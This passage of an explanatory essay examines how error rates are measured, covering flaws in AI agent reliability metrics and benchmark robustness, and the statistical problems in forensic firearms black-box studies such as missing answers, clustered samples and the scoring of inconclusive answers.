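The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The team kept safety separate because including it in the average would make an agent that causes a disaster in 1% of cases look good. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, on the project's website, now covers 24 months of releases and reports the same pattern.

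Some of this gap comes from how the team built the score. Robustness to tool failures and format changes was already close to its maximum, so part of the average had almost no room to rise. The measure of outcome consistency has a more serious problem. For each task, let p be the share of the K runs that succeed and s² the sample variance of the results. The score is the average over all tasks of

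1 − s² / (p(1 − p)),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by p(1 − p) was meant to separate consistency from ability. But when every result is either a success or a failure, s² always equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, any task with mixed results therefore scores 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times, and any task with five identical results scores 1. If 80% of tasks give five identical results, the overall score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. The formula is really just a way of counting unanimous tasks.

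An agent that fails a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent. If its successor solves the task three times out of five, accuracy goes up and consistency goes down. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail more tasks on every run. The basic finding still holds, since an agent whose results vary on many tasks is hard to rely on, however one scores it. But the figures don't show that reliability generally improves more slowly than ability, and newer models have replaced all 14.

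### Answers that flip while the score stays the same

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by comparing total accuracy before and after a change. That method misses errors that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, accuracy stays the same and the agent gets a perfect robustness score.

This kind of cancellation does happen. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks, with and without long strings of meaningless made-up words in front. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different strings. For each question i, they estimated Δᵢ, the change in the chance of a right answer. The average of Δᵢ is the change in the benchmark score. The average of |Δᵢ| measures how much the chance of a right answer changed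 per question, regardless of direction.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the nonsense lowered gpt-5.4's overall score by only 2.1 percentage points, from 81.2%. Its score on individual questions changed by an average of 4.6 points, and fell by an average of 26 points on the worst-affected tenth. The newer gpt-5.5 was steadier. Its overall score changed by 0.3 points, its score on individual questions by an average of 2.4, and its score on the worst-affected tenth by 10. At the other extreme, Mistral-Large-3's score on a graduate-level science test fell by 3 points overall and by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

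Picking out the worst tenth of questions exaggerates the damage, because models will do badly on some questions by chance. To correct for this, the team estimated how large each figure would be by chance alone and subtracted that amount. They ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. More reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so the figures are probably too high for models that reason at length.

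The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were on average uncorrelated with those in another. The lists of worst-affected questions overlapped by 9% (questions on both lists as a share of those on either), against about 5% by chance. Of the four parts, this variation is almost all interaction, so a single difficulty value for each question, as in the Rasch model, could not capture it. Zhang and colleagues found that results tended to change more on questions a model already answered inconsistently, but this did not show whether the model would do better or worse on them. A user who pastes a long document in front of a question therefore can't tell from a stable benchmark score whether the answer to that question is also stable.

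### Whether errors on harder tasks are less systematic

Rerunning a model helps only with errors that come and go. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of a model's errors are of this kind. They split error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

If each run is scored as right or wrong, an item's bias² is e(x)² and its variance is e(x)(1 − e(x)), which add up to e(x). The team calls the share of total error due to variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0.95 for system B, which fails at random on 5% of runs, and 0 for systems A and C, which always fail on the same items. For multiple-choice questions, the team mainly used a version based on the probabilities models give each option, but other versions gave similar results.

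They usually took at least 30 samples per question from 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this pattern. To check, the team split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning. The random share of errors was again larger in the longer group, although accuracy was about the same in both.

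Model size had a less clear effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest ones, but the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others, though their metric counts unanimous tasks and so measures something slightly different.

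If the Qwen3 result holds for current models, rerunning will help least on easy questions, where users are also least likely to check. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the larger models of that time still failed on some items that people find easy, so users couldn't safely skip checking at any level of difficulty. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, but rerunning can't reveal the ones that a model repeats every time.

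## Whether a study's error rate carries over to real cases

Error rates vary so much between items and examiners that a study's overall rate depends heavily on which ones it included. Anyone who applies that rate to real cases assumes that the real items and examiners resemble the tested ones, that the unanswered items would not have changed the result, and that the published margin of error is wide enough. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, for AI benchmarks as well as forensic studies.

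### The mix of easy and hard items

Suppose a system errs on 1% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. If 5% of the items in a test are hard, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. If 40% of the items in actual use are hard, the rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. The error rate in use is then more than four times the rate in the test, although the system is the same.

A tester can correct for this by measuring the error rate on each kind of item and weighting it by that kind's share of real use. But the correction is imprecise if the test included few hard items. If only 50 of 1,000 test items were hard and the system got ten of those wrong, its true error rate on hard items could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%, and the corrected overall rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. A tester who expects users to bring hard items should include plenty of them, even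 if that makes the raw score worse. The mix of items can also change after the test, for instance if people give an AI system harder work as they come to trust it.

The FBI/Ames researchers suggested that because their comparisons were difficult, their error rates give an upper bound for casework. This holds only if real cases are easier in every way that matters. Guns from real crimes may be damaged or corroded, and Cuellar and colleagues found no black-box study that reported using such guns.

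Giving test items to untrained people is one way to find out whether the items are hard. Gutierrez and Prokesch (2024), in *The false promise of firearms examination validation studies*, showed 82 attorneys cartridge-case images from a 2018 study of professional examiners. The attorneys did much worse than the examiners on same-source pairs, but about equally well on different-source pairs. The different-source pairs may therefore not have included any misleading resemblances, so the low false positive rate in the 2018 study is poor evidence that examiners wouldn't be misled by one. The attorneys made only 327 comparisons, too few to reveal a small difference in the rate of a rare error, and all the images came from one study. Someone testing an AI model can run the same check cheaply by giving the benchmark to an old, weak model. If the old model does as well as the new one on some group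 of questions, those questions are too easy to show what the new model can do.

### Who took part and what they compared

Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, reported that the examiners in every black-box study they knew of were volunteers, typically recruited through the mailing lists of professional organisations. The FBI/Ames study was more selective, accepting only fully qualified examiners who were doing casework, belonged to the firearms examiners' association and worked in an accredited public laboratory in the United States or its territories. Even so, Monson, Smith and Bajic (2022), in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study*, described it as designed to give a representative estimate for examiners who testify in court.

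To test that description, Khan and Carriquiry looked up the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database. About 63% belonged to the association and 65% had a public employer, but only 38% met both conditions, so these two of the study's entry rules would have been enough to exclude most of the experts. The database leans towards federal cases, so the 60 are not a representative sample either, but they show that many people outside the study's definition give evidence.

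The exclusions probably lowered the measured error rate. Accredited laboratories must test their examiners' competence, but courts also admit experts from unaccredited ones. In a 2021 study of palm prints by Heidi Eldridge and colleagues, examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false positives, though they were 18% of the participants. It is unknown whether the same holds for firearms examiners.

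Better sampling is possible. Khan and Carriquiry suggest inviting a random sample of an association's members instead of waiting for volunteers. To reach experts who belong to no association, researchers could pick courts at random, list the criminal cases filed there and find out which experts testified. A pilot in one state showed that this is feasible but difficult. Cuellar and colleagues want researchers to survey which firearms and ammunition criminals use, then sample from that list.

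Benchmark questions are a selected sample, much like the volunteers in firearms studies. Testers prefer questions that fit in a short prompt, have one clear answer and can be marked automatically. Real users submit blurred scans, forget attachments and ask questions based on false assumptions, and a benchmark without such items doesn't measure the error rate on them. A company that logs real requests has an advantage over firearms researchers because it can draw a random sample from its logs. People then have to work out the right answers, which is the expensive part.

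### Missing answers

Some examiners sign up for a study but return nothing, and others return only part of their work. Khan and Carriquiry calculated both kinds of nonresponse from published figures.

| Study | Examiners who signed up but returned nothing | Comparisons left unanswered by those who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (Ulery and colleagues) | 33.5% | 0.2% |
| Cartridge cases (Baldwin and colleagues) | 23.2% | 0.06% |
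| Bullets (FBI/Ames) | at least 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Cartridge cases (FBI/Ames) | at least 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Palm prints (Eldridge and colleagues) | 31.1% | 27.5% |

The 35% figures for the FBI/Ames study cover all its rounds. The published false positive rate for bullets, 0.7%, comes from the first round only. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that about 18% of the answers on different-source pairs were missing in that round.

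The effect of a gap depends on why the answers are missing. Let e be the error rate that the study would have found with every answer in. Let π be the share of would-be errors that go missing and θ the share of would-be correct answers that go missing. The study then observes an error rate of

e(1 − π) / (e(1 − π) + (1 − e)(1 − θ)).

If π and θ are equal, the observed error rate is e on average, and the missing answers only make the estimate less precise. If examiners tend to skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, π is larger than θ and the observed rate is too low. Researchers have either dropped examiners who did not finish or analysed whatever answers they received, and both approaches assume that the missing answers are random.

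Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study like the FBI/Ames one, with 173 examiners, 20 comparisons each and 18% of answers missing. They made ten of the examiners very error-prone. When 87% of the would-be errors went missing, the simulated study had an observed error rate of 0.7%, the same as the real one, even though its true rate was 3.6%. It also matched the real study in the number of examiners with no false positives, one, and several.

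The simulation proves that the summary the FBI/Ames team first published could not rule out a much higher rate, but it is weak evidence that the rate was higher. The team later released some first-round data, and Khan and Carriquiry report that these did not fit the simulation. Every false positive came from an examiner who had returned everything, and the examiners who had not returned everything had each returned exactly half. That looks more like people giving up after one packet than skipping difficult pairs, although weaker examiners may be more likely to give up. The number of missing answers also limits how much they could raise the rate. There were about 620, and about one in seven would have to be a false positive for the overall rate to reach 3%. That is roughly twenty times the rate among the answers that arrived.

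The direct evidence that gaps are not random comes from the palm-print study. Of 197 examiners with usable records, 49 left more than half of their comparisons blank. Examiners employed outside the United States made up 19% of the 197 but 29% of those 49. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories were also over-represented, and the corresponding probability was about 3%. Eldridge's team had linked both groups to higher error rates. However, two other groups with higher error rates left no more blanks than their colleagues. These results make the assumption of random gaps doubtful, but they don't provide enough information to calculate a correction.

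In AI tests, answers go missing when a run crashes, exceeds a time limit or loses its connection to a tool. Long, difficult tasks are more likely to hit a time limit, so the missing answers are rarely a random sample. Suppose an agent finishes 900 of 1,000 tasks and gets 45 wrong, for an error rate of 5%. If it would have failed half of the 100 unfinished tasks, its error rate on all 1,000 is 9.5%. An AI tester can usually run the missing tasks again with more time, which is much better than any statistical adjustment. Otherwise the tester should publish how many tasks the agent started and how many it finished.

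### Why thousands of comparisons can count as a few dozen

A study in which a hundred examiners compare cartridge cases from the same two guns provides a lot of information about examiners but very little about guns. If those two guns happen to leave clearly different marks, nearly everyone gets the answer right. Statisticians call such related answers *clustered*, and treating them as independent makes the margin of error too narrow.

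A study with no errors shows how large the effect can be. If all n trials are independent, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

This is the same calculation as for the pharmacist's question, with 2.5% in place of 5% because the interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. The upper end is about 0.09% for 4,000 independent trials and about 18.5% for 18.

A model might correctly answer all 4,000 questions in an arithmetic benchmark made by changing the names and numbers in 18 templates. If success depends entirely on the template, the model has passed 18 trials, and its error rate on new templates could be as high as 18.5%. If the template makes no difference, the upper limit is 0.09%. We can't tell from the perfect score which case is closer to the truth.

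The FBI/Ames study has a similar problem. Its examiners made 2,835 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, and the researchers reported a false positive rate of 0.93% with a confidence interval from 0.55% to 1.57%. But all the cartridge cases came from 37 pistols, which make only 18 pairs if no pistol appears twice. In an appendix, Cuellar and colleagues describe an imaginary population of guns with a far higher error rate that could still have produced the study's low one:

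1. Each gun has a 9.42% chance of being "bad". Whenever examiners compare a cartridge case from a bad gun with one from another gun, they wrongly declare a match.
2. When neither gun is bad, examiners declare a false match 0.6% of the time.
3. Two guns picked at random are both good with probability 0.9058² = 82.05%, so at least one is bad 17.95% of the time. The overall false positive rate is 17.95% + 82.05% × 0.6%, or about 18.4%.
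4. The chance that all 37 pistols in the study are good is 0.9058³⁷, or about 2.6%. If they are, the study has at least a 97.5% chance of finding no more false positives than it really did. Multiplying the two gives a probability of just over 2.5%.

A 95% interval built in this way excludes an error rate only if a result as low as the observed one (or, at the interval's lower end, as high) would have a probability of 2.5% or less in every population with that rate. In the imaginary population, whose error rate is 18.4%, the probability is just over 2.5%, so the interval has to include 18.4%.

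The 18.4% figure is a worst case, not an estimate of the real error rate. It assumes that some guns produce cartridge cases that every examiner confuses with those of every other gun, and nobody has found such a gun. But the calculation shows that the reported limit of 1.57% depends on an assumption about how much guns differ. A milder case is more worrying because it is more plausible. If bad guns misled examiners only a fifth of the time, the overall rate would be about 4.1%, and the interval would still have to include it. Pistols of a single model do differ a good deal in how hard they are to compare. Adding examiners would hardly lower the worst case, but testing ten times as many pistols would lower it from 18.4% to about 2.5%.

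AI benchmarks often contain clusters, such as ten questions about one passage or several bugs from one program. The usual correction is a *clustered standard error*. If sᵢ is the score on question i (1 for right, 0 for wrong), s̄ the average score and n the number of questions, it is

(1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (sᵢ − s̄))²).

When questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. If a model gets 95% of 1,000 questions right, with ten questions on each of 100 passages, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way when the questions are independent. It rises to about 4.3 points when the ten questions on each passage are always right or wrong together. In 2024 Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended clustered standard errors, which correct for this,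 for language-model tests and found that on some popular benchmarks the correction more than tripled the standard error. The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero when a model makes no errors, and it is unreliable with few clusters. For a nearly perfect model tested on 18 templates, the exact limit is safer.

### What flawed studies can still establish

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examination and found the same five flaws in all of them, with minor exceptions:

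- Nobody calculated in advance how many guns and examiners the study needed.
- The guns, ammunition and examiners were not representative of casework.
- The error rates ignored inconclusive answers or in effect counted them as correct.
- The confidence intervals, where there were any, ignored differences between guns.
- Nobody dealt properly with missing answers.

They think any one of the last four is enough to make a study unsound, and that pooling the studies would not help because they share the same flaws. They conclude that the error rates are unknown and that examiners have no scientific basis for using fine marks to say that two bullets came from the same gun.

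Four statisticians had taken a similar position two years earlier in a statement for the defence in *Illinois v. Winfield*, a criminal case in Cook County. In *Firearms and Toolmark Error Rates*, VanderPlas, Khan and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody knows the error rate, blamed the research rather than the examiners, and said they could not support using such evidence in criminal proceedings. According to Smith and Smith (2022), in *The FBI Laboratory Response to the Declaration*, the laboratory formally responded and disagreed with some of the statement's criticisms, which covered six areas, including sampling, missing data and inconclusive results. In a passage that Khan and Carriquiry quote, the laboratory maintained that the studies show that qualified examiners using the standard method are reliable and have a very low false positive rate.

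Both sides have a stake in the dispute. FBI staff helped run the study that the laboratory was defending, and Michael Rosenblum, one of the four statisticians behind the 2024 review, has been an expert witness for the defence.

The studies show that the examiners who took part had skill. They matched most of the same-source cartridge cases and rarely matched different-source ones, which nobody could do by guessing. The critics show that this result does not provide a dependable error rate for other examiners and guns, but they do not show that the rate is high. "No scientific basis" is a stronger claim than "unknown error rate". In the FBI/Ames study, examiners matched about 74% of same-source cartridge cases. Even if they also matched 18% of different-source ones, they would declare a match about four times as often when the gun was the same as when it was different. At the measured rate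 of 0.9%, they would do so about eighty times as often. A jury needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, but a match is informative in either case.

Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that a study can have any one of these flaws and still contribute to a larger body of research. For example, a study with few guns and many examiners could complement one with many guns and few examiners. But they agree that the research as a whole must avoid the flaws and that, judging by the 2024 review, it has not. They therefore disagree with Cuellar and colleagues about the worth of single studies, but not about the verdict on firearms research as a whole.

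Some flaws are also easier to repair than others. *Data Simulation for Firearms Validity Studies*, a follow-up simulation project, separates flaws that damage the data from flaws in how researchers summarise good data. Anyone with the full results can recalculate a confidence interval years later, but if a study included no corroded guns, recalculation can't show how examiners would have done on them. Correcting for missing answers requires a record of which items each examiner was supposed to answer, and the FBI/Ames team released data only on the answers it received. AI testers can avoid this problem by publishing the result for every item, including failed runs, and stating which items share a source.

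### Whether anyone followed the tested procedure

In 1995 a Texas jury convicted Nanon Williams of murder. A Houston police examiner had testified that a bullet from the victim's body was .25 calibre, like Williams's gun, and that there was "no way in the world" another man's .22 pistol had fired it. Later tests showed it was a .22 bullet from that pistol. The examiner had stated the calibre without first looking at the bullet under a microscope, so even a perfect study of microscope comparisons would not provide an error rate for that judgment.

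The Texas Forensic Science Commission's 2024 *Final Report on Complaint*, which followed an inquiry into the case, uses a distinction that Henry Swofford and colleagues drew the same year. *Method performance* is how well a method's results separate same-source from different-source pairs. *Method conformance* is whether the examiner followed the procedure that defines the method. Performance measured in a study applies to a case only if the examiner followed the procedure the study tested.

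It is hard to establish that casework followed the procedure a study tested when laboratories use different procedures under the same name. In firearms examination, some laboratories let examiners rule out a gun because the fine marks differ, some forbid this, and others allow it only if they have the gun. The Texas Forensic Science Commission therefore advised examiners not to present error rates from black-box studies as the accuracy of their work in a particular case. It wants each laboratory to publish two tables based on its own procedure. The first would show how often examiners reached each conclusion on same-source and different-source pairs, and the second would show how often different examiners agreed.

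For an AI system, the tested procedure includes the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the tools and any documents the system can search. Small changes can matter even when the overall score stays the same, as Yorke found with eight set-ups of one model. Software can record these details for every output, so an overseer can check whether the tested procedure was followed far more easily than with a human examiner. The record may still be incomplete, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name, and a web search returns different pages from one month to the next.

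An overseer who suspects such a change can rerun part of the original test. If 300 randomly chosen items all get the same answers as before, the share of test items whose answers have changed is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. Most language models' answers vary a little from run to run, so the overseer also needs to know how often answers differed between runs of the original set-up. If answers now differ clearly more often than that, the system has changed and its error rate has to be measured again.

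## How to score inconclusive answers and abstentions

Researchers can get very different error rates from the same answers, depending on how they count inconclusive ones. Guyll and colleagues note that the calculation would be simple if forensic examiners could only declare a match or a non-match, because every answer would then be right or wrong. But in the first round of the FBI/Ames study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 1,773 of 4,255 cartridge-case comparisons, or 42%. AI models can also reply that they don't know, and testers disagree about how to score those replies.

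### One set of answers, several error rates

The FBI/Ames study divides inconclusive answers into three grades. Grade A means that the fine marks agree to some extent, but not enough for a match. Grade B means that they favor neither a match nor an elimination. Grade C means that they disagree, but not enough for an elimination. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) gives the counts for cartridge cases.

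| | Identification | Inconclusive A | Inconclusive B | Inconclusive C | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 1,056 | 177 | 140 | 22 | 25 | 1,420 |
| Different source | 26 | 177 | 637 | 620 | 1,375 | 2,835 |

The study's published error rates include inconclusive answers in the denominators but not the numerators, which has the same effect as counting them as correct. Other scoring rules give very different rates.

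| How inconclusive answers count | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| As correct (the published rates) | 0.92% | 1.76% |
| Not at all | 1.86% | 2.31% |
| As half an error each | 26.2% | 13.7% |
| As errors | 51.5% | 25.6% |

Cuellar and colleagues prefer a rule that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends for diagnostic tests. The tester counts every inconclusive result first as positive and then as negative, and reports both sets of error rates. Counting all the inconclusive answers as identifications gives a false positive rate of 51.5% (Cuellar and colleagues print 51.4%) and a false negative rate of 1.76%. Counting them all as eliminations gives rates of 0.92% and 25.6%.

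Neither version produces the published pair of 0.92% and 1.76%. To get both low figures, a researcher has to use the answer key to count every inconclusive answer as correct, treating it as an elimination when the guns were different and as an identification when the gun was the same.

The 51.5% is a loose upper bound, because it assumes that examiners would have declared a match in every doubtful different-source comparison. They leaned towards a match in only 177 of those 1,434 comparisons and towards a non-match in 620. If only the answers leaning towards a match became identifications, the false positive rate would be 7.2%, still about eight times the published rate.

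### Why different guns produce more inconclusive answers

Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 51% of the different-source cartridge cases and 24% of the same-source ones. According to Cuellar and colleagues, Heike Hofmann and colleagues examined a range of black-box firearms studies in 2020 and found evidence of the same imbalance, and also found that inconclusive rates may depend on how each region trains its examiners and words its conclusions.

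If unclear marks were the only cause, we would expect inconclusive answers to be about equally common for both kinds of pair. The Texas Forensic Science Commission reports that examiners attribute the imbalance to their reluctance to make eliminations, since an elimination amounts to stating that this gun could never have fired this item, and wear and time can change a gun's fine marks. According to guidelines from the examiners' association, quoted in *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025), many experienced examiners have never made an elimination based on fine marks alone.

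Fingerprint examiners show the opposite pattern. Luby and Kadane counted every answer in the FBI's 2011 study that reached no conclusion, including judgments that a print was unusable. These answers were 2.2 times as common for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. The imbalance therefore depends on the field and the test items, so evaluators should not assume its direction.

An inconclusive answer can itself be evidence in court. Luby and Kadane cite research suggesting that prosecutors may present one as a sign of guilt. But in the FBI/Ames cartridge-case data, examiners gave inconclusive answers about twice as often when the guns were different, so such an answer would slightly favour the defence. Of the three grades of inconclusive answer, A was twice as common when the gun was the same, and C was about fourteen times as common when the guns were different. Grade B, which is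 supposed to be neutral, was more than twice as common when the guns were different.

Laboratory rules against eliminating a gun on fine marks can make an "inconclusive" answer stronger evidence of a different gun. Luby and Kadane looked separately at the examiners in the bullet comparisons who never eliminated a gun on fine marks. These examiners answered "inconclusive" for 99.6% of different-source pairs and 15% of same-source pairs, so an "inconclusive" from them comes close to meaning "probably a different gun".

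### Whether an inconclusive answer can be an error

The argument for counting inconclusive answers as correct is that the evidence is often too poor to support a firmer answer. The Texas Forensic Science Commission points out that an examiner who forces a conclusion from too few visible features could breach the state's professional code, which requires enough data for every reported conclusion. But if inconclusive answers count as correct, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" every time has a perfect record. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) uses this as a deliberately exaggerated example. The commission replied that a Texas police laboratory's former policy on proficiency tests had raised the same problem in practice.

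PCAST left out inconclusive answers, reasoning that the evidence against a defendant usually rests on a definite conclusion. Doing so raises the false positive rate in the 2014 cartridge-case study by Baldwin and colleagues from 1.0% to 1.5%. In a similar dispute over a study of handwriting examiners, Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that the published rate of 3.1% in effect counted inconclusive answers as correct, and that leaving them out gave 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) responded in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive answers neither as errors nor as successes, since these answers also lowered the rate of correct conclusions. They had also reported the rate Kukucka preferred. The choice made little difference in that study because only 15% of the answers were inconclusive.

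Leaving these answers out is a problem too, because examiners can then skip the hardest comparisons without affecting their error rate. The FDA's guidance calls the practice inappropriate for diagnostic tests. Leaving them out can also give absurd results. The examiners who never eliminated a gun on fine marks made a few false identifications and no correct eliminations, so their false positive rate is 0.4% when inconclusive answers count as correct and 100% when they are left out.

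In 2020 Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed scoring answers by whether the marks were clear enough to support a conclusion. If they were, "inconclusive" would be an error. If they weren't, any other answer would be an error, even a correct identification. Answer keys don't record how clear the marks were, so Dror and Scurich suggested relying on a panel of experts or on the majority of examiners in the study.

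Dorfman and Valliant describe how software could decide more objectively which bullet comparisons are truly inconclusive. The software would score how closely the marks on two bullets agree, and researchers would plot how often each score occurs for pairs from the same gun and for pairs from different guns. A score would count as truly inconclusive if neither curve is at least eight times as high as the other at that score. In their invented example, these scores run from 0.46 to 0.61, so an examiner who answers "inconclusive" for a pair scoring 0.40 has made a mistake.

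Counting inconclusive answers as errors can raise an error rate sharply. In the 2020 experiment by Mattijssen and colleagues, examiners found 28.2% of the comparisons they saw inconclusive, and counting all of those as errors would give them an overall error rate of 31.8%. An algorithm in the same experiment reached a conclusion on every pair and erred on 1.25%. Dorfman and Valliant draw no broad conclusion from this, because the experiment covered only one type of mark.

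Swofford and colleagues object that a majority vote measures agreement, not accuracy. If nine examiners answer "inconclusive" about a same-source pair and the tenth correctly declares a match, Dror and Scurich's rule marks the tenth examiner wrong. The objection is sound against voting. It is weaker against a measured score, but that score shows only that the examiner used the marks less well than the software could.

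Some inconclusive answers seem to reflect the examiner's mood or caution more than the marks. When examiners in the FBI/Ames study judged the same cartridge cases twice, they gave the same answer 76% of the time for same-source sets and 62% for different-source sets. Dorfman and Valliant therefore suggest that some inconclusive answers are really refusals to answer, which raises the problem of missing data. Khan and Carriquiry (2023) estimated how missing answers could affect error rates in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*. Under their models, when the reported error rate is 0.4%, the true rate could be at least 8.4% after allowing for ordinary missing answers, and over 28% if inconclusive answers also count as missing. These figures depend on assumptions about what the missing answers would have been, and Khan and Carriquiry do not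 offer the models as a solution.

Biedermann rejects the question of how to score an inconclusive answer, because an error is a mismatch between what an examiner states and the truth, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has stated nothing about the source. Calling the answer wrong requires a judgement about what the examiner ought to have said. Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory to defend such answers in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* To illustrate this kind of defence, suppose that a false identification does fifty times as much harm as an inconclusive answer. An examiner should then declare a match only if the chance of a different source is below one in fifty. If the chance is one in twenty, "inconclusive" is the better report, even though the source is very probably the same.

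Swofford and colleagues agree that an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but they think it can be appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method's rules (method conformance). If a method requires twelve matching features for an identification and the examiner finds fourteen, "inconclusive" is inappropriate. If the examiner finds nine, an identification is inappropriate even if it is true, because nobody has validated identifications based on so few features.

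This position is the most useful one for a laboratory with written thresholds, but firearms examiners mostly lack them. Cuellar and colleagues quote a paper by Baldwin's team, which concluded that the five-point scale, as examiners now apply it, has no consistent meaning across the profession. When the rules are that loose, almost any inconclusive answer can be called appropriate.

### A two-by-three table in place of one rate

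Swofford and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full table of results instead of reducing three possible answers to two error rates. The table has a row each for same-source and different-source pairs, and a column for each possible answer. The Texas Forensic Science Commission filled one in with data from the Houston Forensic Science Center, which had slipped mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work.

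| Houston firearms comparisons | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Different source | 0% | 74% | 26% |

Houston's examiners recognised about two-thirds of the same-source pairs but ruled out only about a quarter of the different-source ones. An innocent person whose gun they examined would therefore usually get an inconclusive result. Reporting only the two error rates, both 0%, would have hidden most of this.

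The zeros also don't prove a zero error rate, as the commission warns. It counts 143 different-source comparisons. If these were independent, a true false positive rate of about 2% would still produce no errors one time in twenty. Only about 37 of the comparisons ended in a definite conclusion, and for those alone, a true rate of about 8% would produce no errors equally often.

Two hypothetical methods, each with a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 1%, show what else we can learn from the table.

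| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

With method 3, inconclusive answers are four times as common for different-source pairs as for same-source pairs, and with method 4 the ratio is reversed. A juror who knew only the error rates could not tell whether an inconclusive answer was evidence for or against a common source.

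Using the table still requires choosing a reference class. The Texas commission also tabulated a commercial proficiency test in which three bullets came from a different gun of the same brand as the suspect's. Nationwide, 19% of the answers on these bullets were false identifications, 49% were inconclusive and 32% were eliminations. Among Texas participants, none were false identifications and 67% were inconclusive. These figures come from only three bullets, but they differ so much from Houston's that neither table could be used for firearms examination in general. This supports the commission's advice that each laboratory publish its own tables. A laboratory can compile the table of agreement between examiners from real cases, because that table doesn't require ground truth.

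### Separating the examiner from the item

A table of pooled answers can't show whether inconclusive answers come from cautious examiners or from unclear items. Luby and Kadane illustrate this with two imaginary studies in which eight examiners judge the same four items and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. In one study, two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do. In the other, all eight examiners answer "inconclusive" on the same item and no others.

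To separate the causes in real data, they work out the share of inconclusive answers given by each examiner and the share received by each item. They then calculate

r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance).

In the study with two cautious examiners r is 1, and in the study with one unclear item it is 0. Luby and Kadane treat the fraction r of inconclusive answers as potential errors and attribute the rest to the choice of items. This gives a *failure rate*:

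failure rate = (errors + r × inconclusive answers) / all answers.

Examiners in real studies see different items, so Luby and Kadane estimate r with a version of the Rasch model, which gives each examiner a tendency to reach conclusions and each item a tendency to allow them. The bullet figures below cover examiners who made at least one elimination on fine marks.

| Comparisons | r | Error rate with inconclusive answers as correct | Failure rate |
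|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 0.07 | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different source | 0.20 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same source | 0.37 | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different source | 0.87 | 0.8% | 50.7% |

When two bullets come from different guns, whether a comparison reaches a conclusion depends mostly on the examiner. One examiner may clear a defendant whose gun did not fire the bullet, while another reaches no conclusion and leaves the defendant under suspicion.

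The failure rates are less dependable than this basic finding. For the examiners who never eliminated a gun on fine marks, r is 0.25 when calculated from the raw shares and 0.995 when estimated with the model, so their failure rate on different-source bullets comes out as either 26% or 99.5%. Nearly all their answers on those pairs were inconclusive, so the data contain little information about how strong each examiner's tendency is. The ratio also doesn't measure caution that all examiners share. If they are all equally reluctant to reach a conclusion, the examiner variance is zero and the method attributes every inconclusive answer to the items.

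Biedermann (2026) welcomes the analysis but objects to the step from variance to potential error. If no single inconclusive answer can be an error, it is hard to see how a fixed share of them can become errors in the study's totals. Luby and Kadane avoid the term "error rate", but Biedermann doubts that courts will know what to do with a failure rate alongside an error rate. Biedermann also insists that "inconclusive" describes what an examiner reports, never a property of the item. Items are only harder or easier to judge, and the sensible quantity is the probability that an examiner reports "inconclusive" given the true source and the item's difficulty.

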